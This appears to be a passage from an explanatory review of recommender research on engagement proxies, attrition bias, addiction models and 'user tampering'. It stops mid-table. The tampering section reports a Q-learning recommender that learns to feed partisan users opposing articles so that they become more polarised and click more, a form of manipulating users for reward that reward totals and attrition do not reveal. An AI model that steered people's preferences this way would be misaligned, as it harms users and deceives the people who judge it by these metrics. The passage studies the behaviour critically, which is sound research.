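The new policy raised the scores of candidates who had received fewer than three recent invitations, if a match was reasonably likely. The boost shrank for candidates who already appeared near the top of many lists. About 3,000 recruiters saw each version from 10 November to 8 December 2025, and the analysis covered roughly 20,000 candidates for each version.

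The odds of churn were 4.3% lower with the retention-focused ranking (an odds ratio of 0.957). If 30% of candidates would otherwise have left, about 29.1% would leave under this ranking. However, the p-value was 0.128, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in eight if the policy had no effect. The result is compatible with a small benefit or no benefit. Many candidates also appeared in lists from both groups of recruiters, which makes the effect of the ranking harder to isolate. Among candidates who appeared in only one group's lists, the estimate was similar, at 0.948, but even more uncertain.

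There were 5.4% more matches under the new policy, though the difference was again not statistically significant, so the test gives no sign that boosting neglected candidates reduced the number of matches. It is less clear whether the policy helped those candidates, because Ute and colleagues did not check whether they received more invitations, and some people who stop logging in to a job site have presumably found a job.

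### Proxies for retention at Netflix and elsewhere

Netflix charges by the month, so members who stay are repeatedly deciding to pay. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention the company's north star but consider it impractical to optimise on its own. Their policies learn from a proxy reward, which might combine whether a member played a title, finished it and gave it a thumbs up. Since a member may take weeks to finish a series, a separate model predicts the responses that haven't come in yet, so that training doesn't have to wait.

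A proxy of this kind can improve when the outcome it stands for does not. Pan and colleagues say that improved models often score higher on the proxy and then produce flat or even negative results in A/B tests. They take this as a sign that the proxy needs changing.

Their colleagues still use the approach in *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Netflix ranker built on a large language model. Training gives more weight to the kinds of engagement that past data link to users coming back, exploring more of the catalogue or watching over a longer period. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the company's core metric rose by a statistically significant 0.006%.

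In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) say that Netflix's recommender optimises signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for long-term retention. They compared a frozen version of the recommender with the regularly updated one for 60 days in 2025, across 8.5 million subscribers. The updates increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. Their results cover viewing and ratings, so they can't show how much those gains improved retention.

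Choosing a proxy requires evidence that it predicts later visits. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a Google study, compared people who initially visited a large platform equally often, and looked for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits over the next five months. Without such a comparison, almost any activity would seem to predict more visits, because heavy users do more of everything and come back more often.

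*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) tests which behaviours come before a move from low to sustained higher use of Pinterest. Clicks on Pins, the items that Pinterest recommends, were a positive sign until the analysis took account of how many items people had seen. Among people who had seen the same number, those who clicked more were less likely to become regular users, while saving items remained a positive sign. This is a correlation, but it counts against treating a high CTR as a sign of future loyalty.

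Even with a well-chosen proxy, retention may increase much less than the behaviour the system trains on. In the Pinterest test described earlier, *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports that seven-day revisits with a click rose by 1.18% to 1.42%, depending on whether one counts actions or people, while the number of active users rose by 0.10%.

### When people return more and watch less

Viewing time and return visits can move in opposite directions, but they can also rise together. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on Kuaishou's main feed in which time in the app rose by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048%.

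In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a small change to the recommender policy on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. The existing policy was trained to treat every click as a sign of interest. The researchers suspected that many clicks lead to what they call tolerance, where someone keeps watching for a while after losing interest. They relabelled a click as tolerance if the person then watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. Two tests treated these clicks as negative, and two others treated them as weakly positive. Each test ran for a week with 80,000 users in the experimental group.

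| Treatment of tolerance clicks | Next-day return | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, first test | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Negative, second test | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weakly positive, first test | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weakly positive, second test | +0.58% | −1.77% |

(These are the published averages. Simple means of the daily figures differ somewhat for next-day return, but all four are positive.)

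Next-day return rose in all four tests, while viewing time fell in three. A company that judged the change by viewing time would probably have rejected it. Zou and colleagues think the lost minutes were mostly time people had been wasting. If so, judging by viewing time rewards a harm that judging by retention penalises. The explanation fits their surveys, in which people described tolerance as frustrating, but the researchers did not ask the users in the experiment how they felt. The effects are also small compared with the daily variation. In the third test, the change in next-day return ranged from −1.82% to +2.70% across days, so chance could account for part of the average.

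### Other reasons to stay or leave

Zou and colleagues caution that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. People may also return for their contacts, as when someone dislikes a social network's feed but opens it daily because the parents' group for their child's school is there. A subscriber who has lost interest still counts as retained until the contract ends or they remember to cancel. In each case the attrition rate is low for reasons that have little to do with the recommendations, and a policy could get worse without raising it much. The next section covers models in which people keep using a service that gives them almost nothing.

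Departures are just as ambiguous. People leave a dating app when they meet someone and a revision site when they pass the exam. They leave a good service when a better one opens, because their decision depends on how the service compares with the alternatives. They also leave because they lose interest in a hobby, have a baby or run short of money. If such events are equally common in both groups of an A/B test, they add noise without favouring either policy. But if one policy helps people find jobs sooner, they also leave sooner, which raises the attrition rate and makes the policy look worse.

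Attrition reflects a harm only if the user notices it, connects it with the service and has somewhere better to go, all before the measurement period ends. The user who stayed up until 3 a.m. noticed the harm but still came back the next evening.

### A successful test and a smaller service

Even if people left only because of bad recommendations, a short test could mislead, because its users are those who stayed under the old policy. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a model in which new users arrive in every period and existing ones may leave for good. The chance that a user leaves is

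(1 − q) × (1 − e).

Here q is the quality of the recommendations, and CTR could serve as a proxy for it. The other term, e, covers everything the recommender can't observe, such as the user's job or personality. A user with a high e has few reasons to leave apart from the quality of the recommendations.

In Ma's worked case, there are four equally common types of newcomer. Half get recommendations of quality 75% under the old policy, and half get 25%. Within each half, e is 3/4 for some people and 1/4 for the others. The new policy lowers the quality for the well-served half to 45/64, about 70.3%, and raises it for the badly served half to 7/16, about 43.8%. The hazards and average stays follow from the formula:

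| Type of user | Old hazard | New hazard | Old average stay (periods) | New average stay (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well served, e = 3/4 | 6.3% | 7.4% | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Well served, e = 1/4 | 18.8% | 22.3% | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Badly served, e = 3/4 | 18.8% | 14.1% | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Badly served, e = 1/4 | 56.3% | 42.2% | 1.8 | 2.4 |

If one unit of new users (say, a million people) arrives per period, the population eventually settles at the level where departures equal arrivals. That level is the average of the four stays, 7.11 units under the old policy and 6.86 under the new one. A test that lasts one period gives a different impression:

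| Measure | Old policy, settled | New policy, during the test | New policy, settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Churn per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| User population | 7.11 | 7.11 at the start | 6.86 |

Three quarters of the users in the test are well served, because well-served users had been staying longer. Average quality is 0.75 × 70.3% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 63.7%. Departures rise from 0.5 units to 0.594 among the well served and fall from 0.5 to 0.375 among the badly served. Total departures fall from 1 unit to 0.969, so the new policy improves churn as well as average quality.

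The loss appears later because the length of a stay depends on 1 divided by the hazard. Raising the hazard from 6.3% to 7.4% adds few departures in any one period, but it shortens the stay of the most loyal users by two and a half periods each. Two of the four types lose a total of 3.4 periods, and the other two gain a total of 2.4. The population grows for two periods, then shrinks, and is below its old level by the seventh period. Average quality falls below 62.5% by the fourth period.

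Ma describes the new policy as harmful to the system, which is right if success means more users. Whether it is worse for the users themselves depends on how one counts them. The average quality a newcomer gets rises from 50% to 57%, because half of newcomers gain a lot and the other half lose a little. The long-run figures don't show this gain because they weight users by how long they stay, so a user who stays 16 periods on average counts about nine times as much as one who stays 1.8.

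The same formulas also produce the opposite case. Suppose a policy raises quality for well-served users to 77% and cuts it for badly served users to 17%. In a one-period test, average quality falls to 62% and churn rises slightly to 14.25%, so a designer would reject the policy. In the long run, though, the population would grow to 7.40 and average quality would reach 64%. A designer using either long-run metric would favor the policy, even though average recommendation quality for newcomers would be 47% instead of 50%, and badly served users would get worse recommendations and leave sooner.

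Ma's results are theoretical, and the conditions for a misleading success are fairly narrow. The proportional gain for the badly served must be more than nine times the proportional loss for the well served (here it is 75% against 6.25%). The model also assumes a mature service that people can freely join and leave, so it does not fit a monopoly whose users have nowhere else to go. The Netflix comparison of two-week and two-month decisions suggests that most real test results do not reverse, at least over that period.

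### Averages over the people who remain

CTR can rise through departures alone, with no change of policy. Suppose a service starts with 1,000 users and shows each of them 100 articles a month. Half are well served, click on 20% of the articles and have a 10% chance of leaving each month. The other half click on 5% and have a 50% chance of leaving. Nobody new joins, and no one's tastes change. (The figures are again invented.)

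| Month | Well-served users | Badly served users | Clicks | CTR | Share who leave that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 12,500 | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 450 | 250 | 10,250 | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 405 | 125 | 8,725 | 16.5% | 19.4% |

CTR rises and attrition falls, each by a third, although nobody is getting better recommendations. Both figures improve because the users who clicked least were also the most likely to leave, and they have left. The effect was smaller in the ten-user feed, where CTR was 15% overall and 16.4% among the seven users who stayed. Results from a satisfaction survey sent only to current users would improve for the same reason.

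The remedy is to divide clicks by everyone who started, including those who left. Clicks per original user fall from 12.5 in the first month to 8.7 in the third. A/B tests need the same denominator, because if one policy drives more people away, the remaining users are no longer comparable across groups.

Counting only the users who remain can reverse a comparison between policies, as in an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues. On the first recommendation, Category 1 has a CTR of 36.8% and Category 2 has 39.4%. Always recommending Category 1 quickly drives away Type Y users, who click on it less often, so its CTR among the remaining users rises to 40.0% on the second recommendation and 43.0% on the third. Category 2's CTR stays at 39.4%. An analyst who looked only at users who reached the third recommendation would choose Category 1, even though always recommending it gets fewer clicks per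 person overall.

Averages can also make a better policy look worse. In Aridor and colleagues' experiment, subscribers with the updated recommender watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the shares of titles watched that long and rated positively both fell slightly. One likely reason is that better recommendations led people to try extra titles they were less sure about, which lowered the averages.

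Departures also change what the next policy learns. In the 1,000-user example, badly served users receive half of the articles shown in the first month and less than a quarter of those shown in the third. A policy retrained on the third month's log would have no new data from the 375 badly served users who had already left.

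## Why people may keep using a service that does little for them

A policy trained only on the people who remain will do well if they are glad to be there, but someone can open an app every day, click on plenty of items and get almost nothing out of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can happen even when a company only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the host judges by how much the guest eats, the host will refill the bowl in both cases.

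### A user with two selves

The model splits the user into a reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, so "welfare" here means getting what one wants on reflection. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
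- W is the value of the user's outside option for the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Once it has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user takes the next one whether or not the reflective self wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

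The session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user takes a first item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, only impulse keeps the user there. They take one unwanted item with probability p and a second with probability p², so the expected number is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). Each unwanted item costs W, because the time could have gone elsewhere. Adding the phases gives

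expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If expected welfare is below zero, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
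| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.84 | (would be 5.25) | 0 | 0 |

If a company made its content more and more moreish, sessions would double in length before users quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quitting "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. For any fixed v and q, raising p lengthens sessions until the user quits, so sessions are longest at the highest p the user will accept, where the user's benefit is zero.

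No one leaves while p is between 0 and 5/6, so attrition does not show the loss until the whole benefit is gone. CTR may even rise as the benefit shrinks. If the feed shows one item at a time and each session ends with an item the user doesn't click, CTR rises from 83% (5 of 6) to 91% (10 of 11). Penalising a learner for every lost user would stop it from raising p past 5/6, but not from raising it that far.

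Immorlica and colleagues' clickbait model also leaves users with no net gain when they are identical. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) reaches the same result with a different model, in which a platform can make its service more addictive, and so less worth joining but harder to stop using. A long-run self decides whether to join, and short-run selves decide how much time to spend. In one example, a user who spends time a on a service with addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(a − d) and gives up time worth 0.5a. If d is 0, the user spends 0.69 units of time and has a net gain of 0.15. A platform without rivals raises d to 0.31, and the user then spends a full unit of time for no net gain.

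This doesn't happen if the user has no more than 0.69 units of time to spare, since a more addictive service could not take up any more of it. A daily limit set at that level would restore the whole gain of 0.15. Competition makes services less addictive when people have plenty of time, because a user can drop one service and keep the rest, but more addictive when time is scarce, because rivals try to take it from each other. Platforms that earn only a fixed price have no reason to be addictive, because they earn no more when people stay longer.

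### Users who misjudge their lapses or cannot easily leave

Both models assume that people foresee their own lapses. This assumption is less demanding than it sounds in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the user needs to know only the average benefit of a visit, not p or q. Someone who has used an app for years may have a fair idea of that average. But Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems.

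Suppose the user in the example expects to take only half as many unwanted items as they really will. They will keep visiting until they take ten per session, because they expect only five at that point. Sessions are then 15 items long and welfare is −5. Attrition is still zero, though the service does the user as much harm as it did good at p = 0. A user who overestimates their lapses would make the opposite mistake and quit a service that was still worth using.

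The welfare level at which users leave also falls below zero when leaving means losing something they value. If a user loses 2 per session by staying away, perhaps because they miss messages from friends, they will put up with seven unwanted items in a 12-item session, which gives them a welfare of −2. The visit is no worse for them than staying away, but they would be better off if they could get the messages without the feed.

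People may leave a service before it becomes worthless to them. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, let the probability of continuing depend on the user's accumulated satisfaction. A run of poor recommendations can then make leaving somewhat more likely while the service is still worth having, so attrition penalises smaller harms. Their model also includes friction, which makes people who have left less likely to start again than current users are to continue. Friction normally lowers the platform's revenue, but it can also lead the best policy to offer more satisfying content, because users who leave are harder to win back. This differs from making it hard to leave, which protects a bad policy.

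People also differ in what else they could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the number of users then carries information that session length doesn't. To see how much, suppose five users have outside options worth 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4 per item, with v and q as before. The five wanted items are worth 10 in total, so each user visits only if the session length times W is at most 10.

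| Session length | Users who visit | Items in total | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 3.2 |

Engagement among the people who still visit rises all the way down the table, but total engagement across everyone who started peaks at about seven items per session, when users still have more than half of their original benefit. Attrition is therefore more useful here than with a single user. It is still a late signal, since welfare has fallen by 40% before anyone leaves. Each person who leaves has already lost their entire benefit, and those with the worst alternatives leave last.

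The basic model also holds the content and the user's tastes fixed. In a second version by Kleinberg and colleagues, each item is worth less to the reflective self than the one before, and the user plans to stop sooner when the content is more moreish. Session length then rises with p, except that it drops each time the user decides to stop one item earlier. A company might notice those drops before it lost the user.

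### When longer sessions are better

More engagement can also mean more welfare. With p = 0 again, sessions average five items and welfare is 5. If better content then raises q to 0.9, the user wants ten items on average and gets ten, so welfare rises to 10. When moreishness produced sessions of the same average length, welfare was 0.

An analyst might hope to separate the two cases by looking at the whole spread of session lengths. That would work for this pair, but not in general, because p and q affect session length in exactly the same way. Let v = 4 and W = 1:

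| | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wanted | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| Mostly unwanted | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |

The two rows have the same distribution of session lengths, so no amount of session data could tell them apart. The formula for session length also doesn't include v, so if every item became twice as valuable, people who already used the service would stay exactly as long as before. Distinguishing the cases requires other information, such as users' own reports, which a later section covers.

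Raising p can benefit users, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v = 2 + p, with W = 1 and q = 0.8. As p rises from 0 to 0.55, sessions grow from 5 items to 6.2 and welfare rises from 5 to 6.5. As p rises further, sessions keep growing but welfare falls, reaching zero when sessions are 14.5 items long. A company that kept raising p to increase engagement would therefore help its users at first, but eventually they would get no net benefit from the service.

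Even for users with no impulsive self, higher engagement can mean lower welfare if content holds their interest for longer but is worth less per item, as when a repair video takes ten minutes when two would have been enough. With p = 0, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 and cutting v from 2 to 1.2 doubles the session to ten items but reduces welfare from 5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximising engagement fails to maximise welfare, the more engaging content is either more moreish, or longer-lasting and less valuable.

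Engagement is provably a good target in this model if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose p, which measures how moreish content is, is at most 0.1, and v, its value, is between 1.95 and 2.05. If the policy that is best for users has sessions of five items, maximising engagement instead lowers their welfare by at most 0.73, from roughly 5. Checking whether a real service meets these conditions would require data from outside the model.

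The user's alternatives can decide whether the same recommendation helps or hurts. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024), each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. With equal weights and invented values, the choices might be:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Average |
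|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Comedy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Revising for an exam | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

If the user would otherwise be scrolling, recommending the documentary makes no difference, because they will still scroll, which is worth 1 to them. Recommending the comedy gives them something worth 3. On the night before an exam, the same comedy draws them away from revision worth 6, so the best policy is to recommend nothing tempting. When it recommends the comedy, the service records one play on either night. One of the researchers gives a real example of the first problem. They rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, then finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

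### What it costs to steer a recommender

A dissatisfied user could stay and try to teach the recommender by refusing the items that tempt them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The person's reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive self decides how long to listen. The recommender maximises listening time and infers the type of user from each acceptance or refusal.

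Suppose the person plays ten songs on average after accepting the singer and four after accepting calm music. To make calm music the better choice for the recommender, they have to accept the singer less than 40% of the time. Each refusal has a price, because the singer's songs are still worth something. Say that a session of calm music is worth 10 to them and a session of the singer is worth 8, and that they discount each later recommendation by a factor γ. Their two simplest options are:

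- accept the singer every time, which is worth 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ);
- refuse once and get calm music from then on, which is worth 0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ).

Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so the person has to look more than five recommendations ahead. In general, the horizon must be longer than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)),

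where r(b) is the value of the item the user prefers on reflection and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. If the singer were worth 9, the person would have to look more than ten recommendations ahead, and if the singer were worth 5, more than two. Small losses are therefore the hardest to correct, even though they recur at every recommendation.

The threshold applies when other users' behaviour has made the tempting item the default. People whose tastes are common enough can steer the recommender more easily. A person who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the singer every time, so the recommender keeps suggesting the singer. They lose 2 at each recommendation but still get 8, so they have no reason to leave if their alternative is worth nothing. Measured engagement rises because they listen for longer, and attrition does not reflect the loss because they stay.

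Users need a shorter horizon when they have an easy way to signal disinterest. Suppose the service adds a button that takes 0.2 in effort to press. In Shirali's model, the person can then press it and still accept the singer just under 40% of the time, which is a smaller sacrifice than refusing outright, so the horizon they need falls from 5 to 3.5. These figures probably understate the difficulty, because the model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the recommender has an accurate model of their strategy. In practice, users may not know whether pressing such a button has any effect.

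### Models of addiction

In the two-selves model, staying up late tonight does not make a person more likely to stay up late tomorrow. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) give the usual economic definition of addiction, which adds this link by combining self-control problems with habit formation, where using something now increases later use. They stress that people can overuse a service in this sense and still benefit from it overall.

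The standard economic model represents habit as a stock S that grows with consumption C and fades at a rate δ:

next period's S = (1 − δ)S + C.

A larger stock of past consumption makes further consumption more attractive (reinforcement) but can lower the person's baseline wellbeing (tolerance). In the "rational" version of the theory, people foresee both effects and choose the best path, so heavy use is not in itself a mistake.

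Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a model of this kind to viewing logs from two datasets, one with 10,000 volunteers and the other with 1,411 users of Kuaishou. The stock was a discounted total of earlier viewing in the same session. They found a positive reinforcement effect in both datasets but almost none in the logs of an online shop.

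It is doubtful that this amounts to addiction. Xu and colleagues measured a video's utility as its predicted click-through rate plus the share of the video that the user watched. They thus assumed that behaviour reveals what people want, which is false in the two-selves model. Someone absorbed in an excellent series could produce the same positive effect as someone who can't stop watching rubbish. Watching time also appears on both sides of their equation, so part of the fit is automatic.

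Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate a user and a recommender that learn from each other. The user has a habitual system, which repeats what has paid off before, and a goal-directed system, which plans ahead using a model of the world. The value of an action is

Q = β × Q(goal-directed) + (1 − β) × Q(habitual).

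In the simulation, a user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use social media. Brief use can turn into prolonged use, with a probability of 50% in one setting, and this can have harmful after-effects. The simulation counts users as addicted when they choose short-term rewards too often compared with the best long-term strategy.

In a simulation with a recommender that maximised engagement, most users who found the majority of content addictive became addicted, while those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left the platform. The users who left were therefore the least harmed, and those who stayed were more likely to be addicted.

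Livella and colleagues then added a second module to the recommender. The first module earned a point when the user accepted a recommendation and lost one when the user refused, while the second earned a point when the user avoided content and lost one for prolonged use. Addiction fell, but many users eventually left, so a company judging by retention might have rejected the change. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users alternated between social media and healthy activities, and addiction fell without reducing engagement.

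These users are synthetic, and the researchers decided in advance which content was addictive and what it did to people. The simulations can therefore show that retention and harm may go together, but not how often they do. An earlier version, *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025), bears more directly on the assumption of foresight. When it removed the healthy state from what simulated users could anticipate, many more of them became addicted. This included users with an equal mix of habit and planning, whose planning did not protect them because they could not see that they had anything better to do.

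## How a policy can gain clicks by changing its users

Most of the models above treat the user's tastes as fixed. If recommendations can change what people want, a policy can also raise its score by turning its users into people who click more. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates two forms of this. A recommender can drive away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or it can change the interests of the people who stay. This section is mainly about the second form, since departures were discussed earlier.

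### Giving up clicks now to get more later

Take a left-wing reader who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose that each right-wing article in the feed makes this reader more partisan, multiplying their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, up to a ceiling of 75%. (The 1.1 is invented, but the other figures come from a simulation described below.) Two policies with 30 recommendations each would do as follows:

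- Thirty left-wing articles get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average.
- Seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones get 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks.

The second policy raises CTR from 40% to 60%. The right-wing articles increase the reader's partisanship, a latent state, which makes the reader more likely to click on left-wing articles. A learner that adds up rewards over the whole sequence credits those clicks to the earlier right-wing articles.

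A learner that counts only the next click would never show this reader a right-wing article, because doing so loses 0.3 clicks. But one such article also adds 0.04 clicks to every left-wing recommendation after it, so showing it increases total clicks if at least eight follow. The learner can find this strategy by trying different sequences and keeping those that get more clicks, without any concept of politics or persuasion.

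### Two definitions of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the recommender's choices, the user's latent interests, the recorded state and the reward. One path is the intended one:

recommendation → recorded clicks → reward.

The other path runs through the user:

recommendation → user's later interests → later recorded clicks → later reward.

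Through the second path, the recommender can affect its reward by changing the user. If some change in the user's interests would increase that reward, changing the user is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve the final goal of reward. By the first definition, tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's latent interests.

A learner may never act on such a goal, so the second definition compares the learned policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later interests. A recommender *exploits* tampering if the two policies recommend different things in at least one recorded state. In the example, the hypothetical policy would show only left-wing articles, so the learner exploits tampering by showing the seven right-wing ones.

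Neither definition requires harm, so a policy that interested users in mathematics in order to gain clicks on puzzles would also count as tampering. The second definition is hard to apply to a live service, because no one can train a second policy on users who are unaffected by recommendations.

### Why the reward function is not at fault

User tampering resembles reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its own reward function evaluates outcomes. In the example, though, the reward for a click stays at 1, as the designer intended. The policy instead changes the chance that the user clicks, which is part of the transition function. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore describe the problem as transition tampering.

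Remedies for reward tampering don't carry over easily to recommenders. Several of them require that a hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes next. Here the hidden quantity is the user's interests, and a recommender can learn from clicks only because the user's interests affect clicks.

Another remedy is to model the user's interests at the start and reward the learner for the engagement that this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The learner would then gain nothing by changing the user. But someone who became interested in politics through a friend would keep getting the old feed. To update the model safely, the designer would have to separate changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

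### A simulation with three news sources

To find out whether a standard learner would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulated service with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Its five users begin with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
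| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Each run picks a user at random and makes 30 recommendations, with a reward of 1 per click. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Likewise, when a right-wing user gets a left-wing article, their chance of clicking on right-wing articles is multiplied by such a factor. No click probability can exceed 75%, because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything.

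The learner's only inputs are the numbers of articles shown and clicked from each source. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each recorded state and revises the estimates with experience. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning over the deep-learning version that companies would use because the basic version provably converges to the best policy. If a policy without tampering had been best, the learner should have ended up with it.

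For left-wing users, the learned policy has three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the run, it shows mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the responses reveal what kind of user this is.
2. In the second quarter, it shows mostly right-wing articles, although they get few clicks.
3. In the second half, it shows mostly left-wing articles to a user who is now more likely to click on them.

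Right-wing users got the same treatment, with left and right swapped. The same phases appeared with four types of user not included in the training, such as one who began by clicking on 50% of left-wing articles and 5% of the rest. The centrist user got mostly centrist articles throughout. The polarisation rule does not apply to centrists, so showing them other articles would not have increased clicks.

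For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a crude policy by hand. It recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to whichever source has the best click rate so far. It earned similar total reward, so reward did not distinguish a policy that exploited tampering from one that didn't. Attrition could not have distinguished them either, because every simulated user stays for all 30 recommendations.

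Because the scores were similar, tampering also brought little more reward than the crude policy. Yet the learner arrived at essentially the same tampering policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so a designer can't assume that a learner will avoid tampering with users just because an acceptable alternative scores nearly as well.

The crude policy also polarises users, because about three of its ten random articles come from the side a partisan user opposes, and it probably gets some of its clicks this way. This doesn't count as exploiting tampering, because the policy follows a fixed rule and would make the same choices in a world without polarisation. Finding out how much each policy changed its users requires a measure of preference shift, which a later section covers.

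### Harmful content that the service never recommends

A policy can also move people towards harmful content that it never shows them. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a service that filters out everything harmful. At each step, the user either clicks on a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and picks freely from everything available, including harmful items elsewhere on the internet. The probability of harm is therefore

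(1 − CTR) × (harmful items' share of the user's free choices).

That share depends on the user's tastes. The model represents tastes and items as lists of numbers, and an item appeals more to a user whose list is similar. After each choice, the user's tastes move towards the chosen item, with some pull back to where they started:

new tastes = β × original tastes + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current tastes.

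If tastes never changed, the harmful share would be constant and the service could reduce harm only by raising CTR. Chee and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest CTR would then also cause the least harm. Under this assumption, adding even a large penalty for harm to the objective would not change the best policy.

When tastes do change, two policies with equal CTRs can differ greatly in harm. Suppose a service can recommend either thrillers that are harmless but resemble harmful videos, or comedies that don't. In the long run the figures might be (they are invented, but fit the model):

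| The service keeps recommending | CTR | Harmful share of free choices | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Comedies | 80% | 1% | 0.2% |

If the user is slightly more likely to click on a thriller at the start, a designer who treats tastes as fixed will choose thrillers, however large the penalty for harm. Chee and colleagues use a case like this in their main negative result, which shows that it doesn't help to repeatedly recalculate the user's tastes and choose the best policy for them. The designer still treats tastes as fixed in each round, and so picks thrillers again. If the designer gives harm enough weight, the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. CTR doesn't reflect the harm in this case because it is the same for both policies.

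Chee and colleagues also ran simulations that started from real film ratings, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's guide for parents rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. One policy maximised CTR on the assumption that tastes were fixed. The other took changing tastes into account and had a penalty for harm. The long-run averages were:

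| Genre | CTR, fixed tastes assumed | CTR, changing tastes and harm considered | Harm, fixed tastes assumed | Harm, changing tastes and harm considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8% | 81.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
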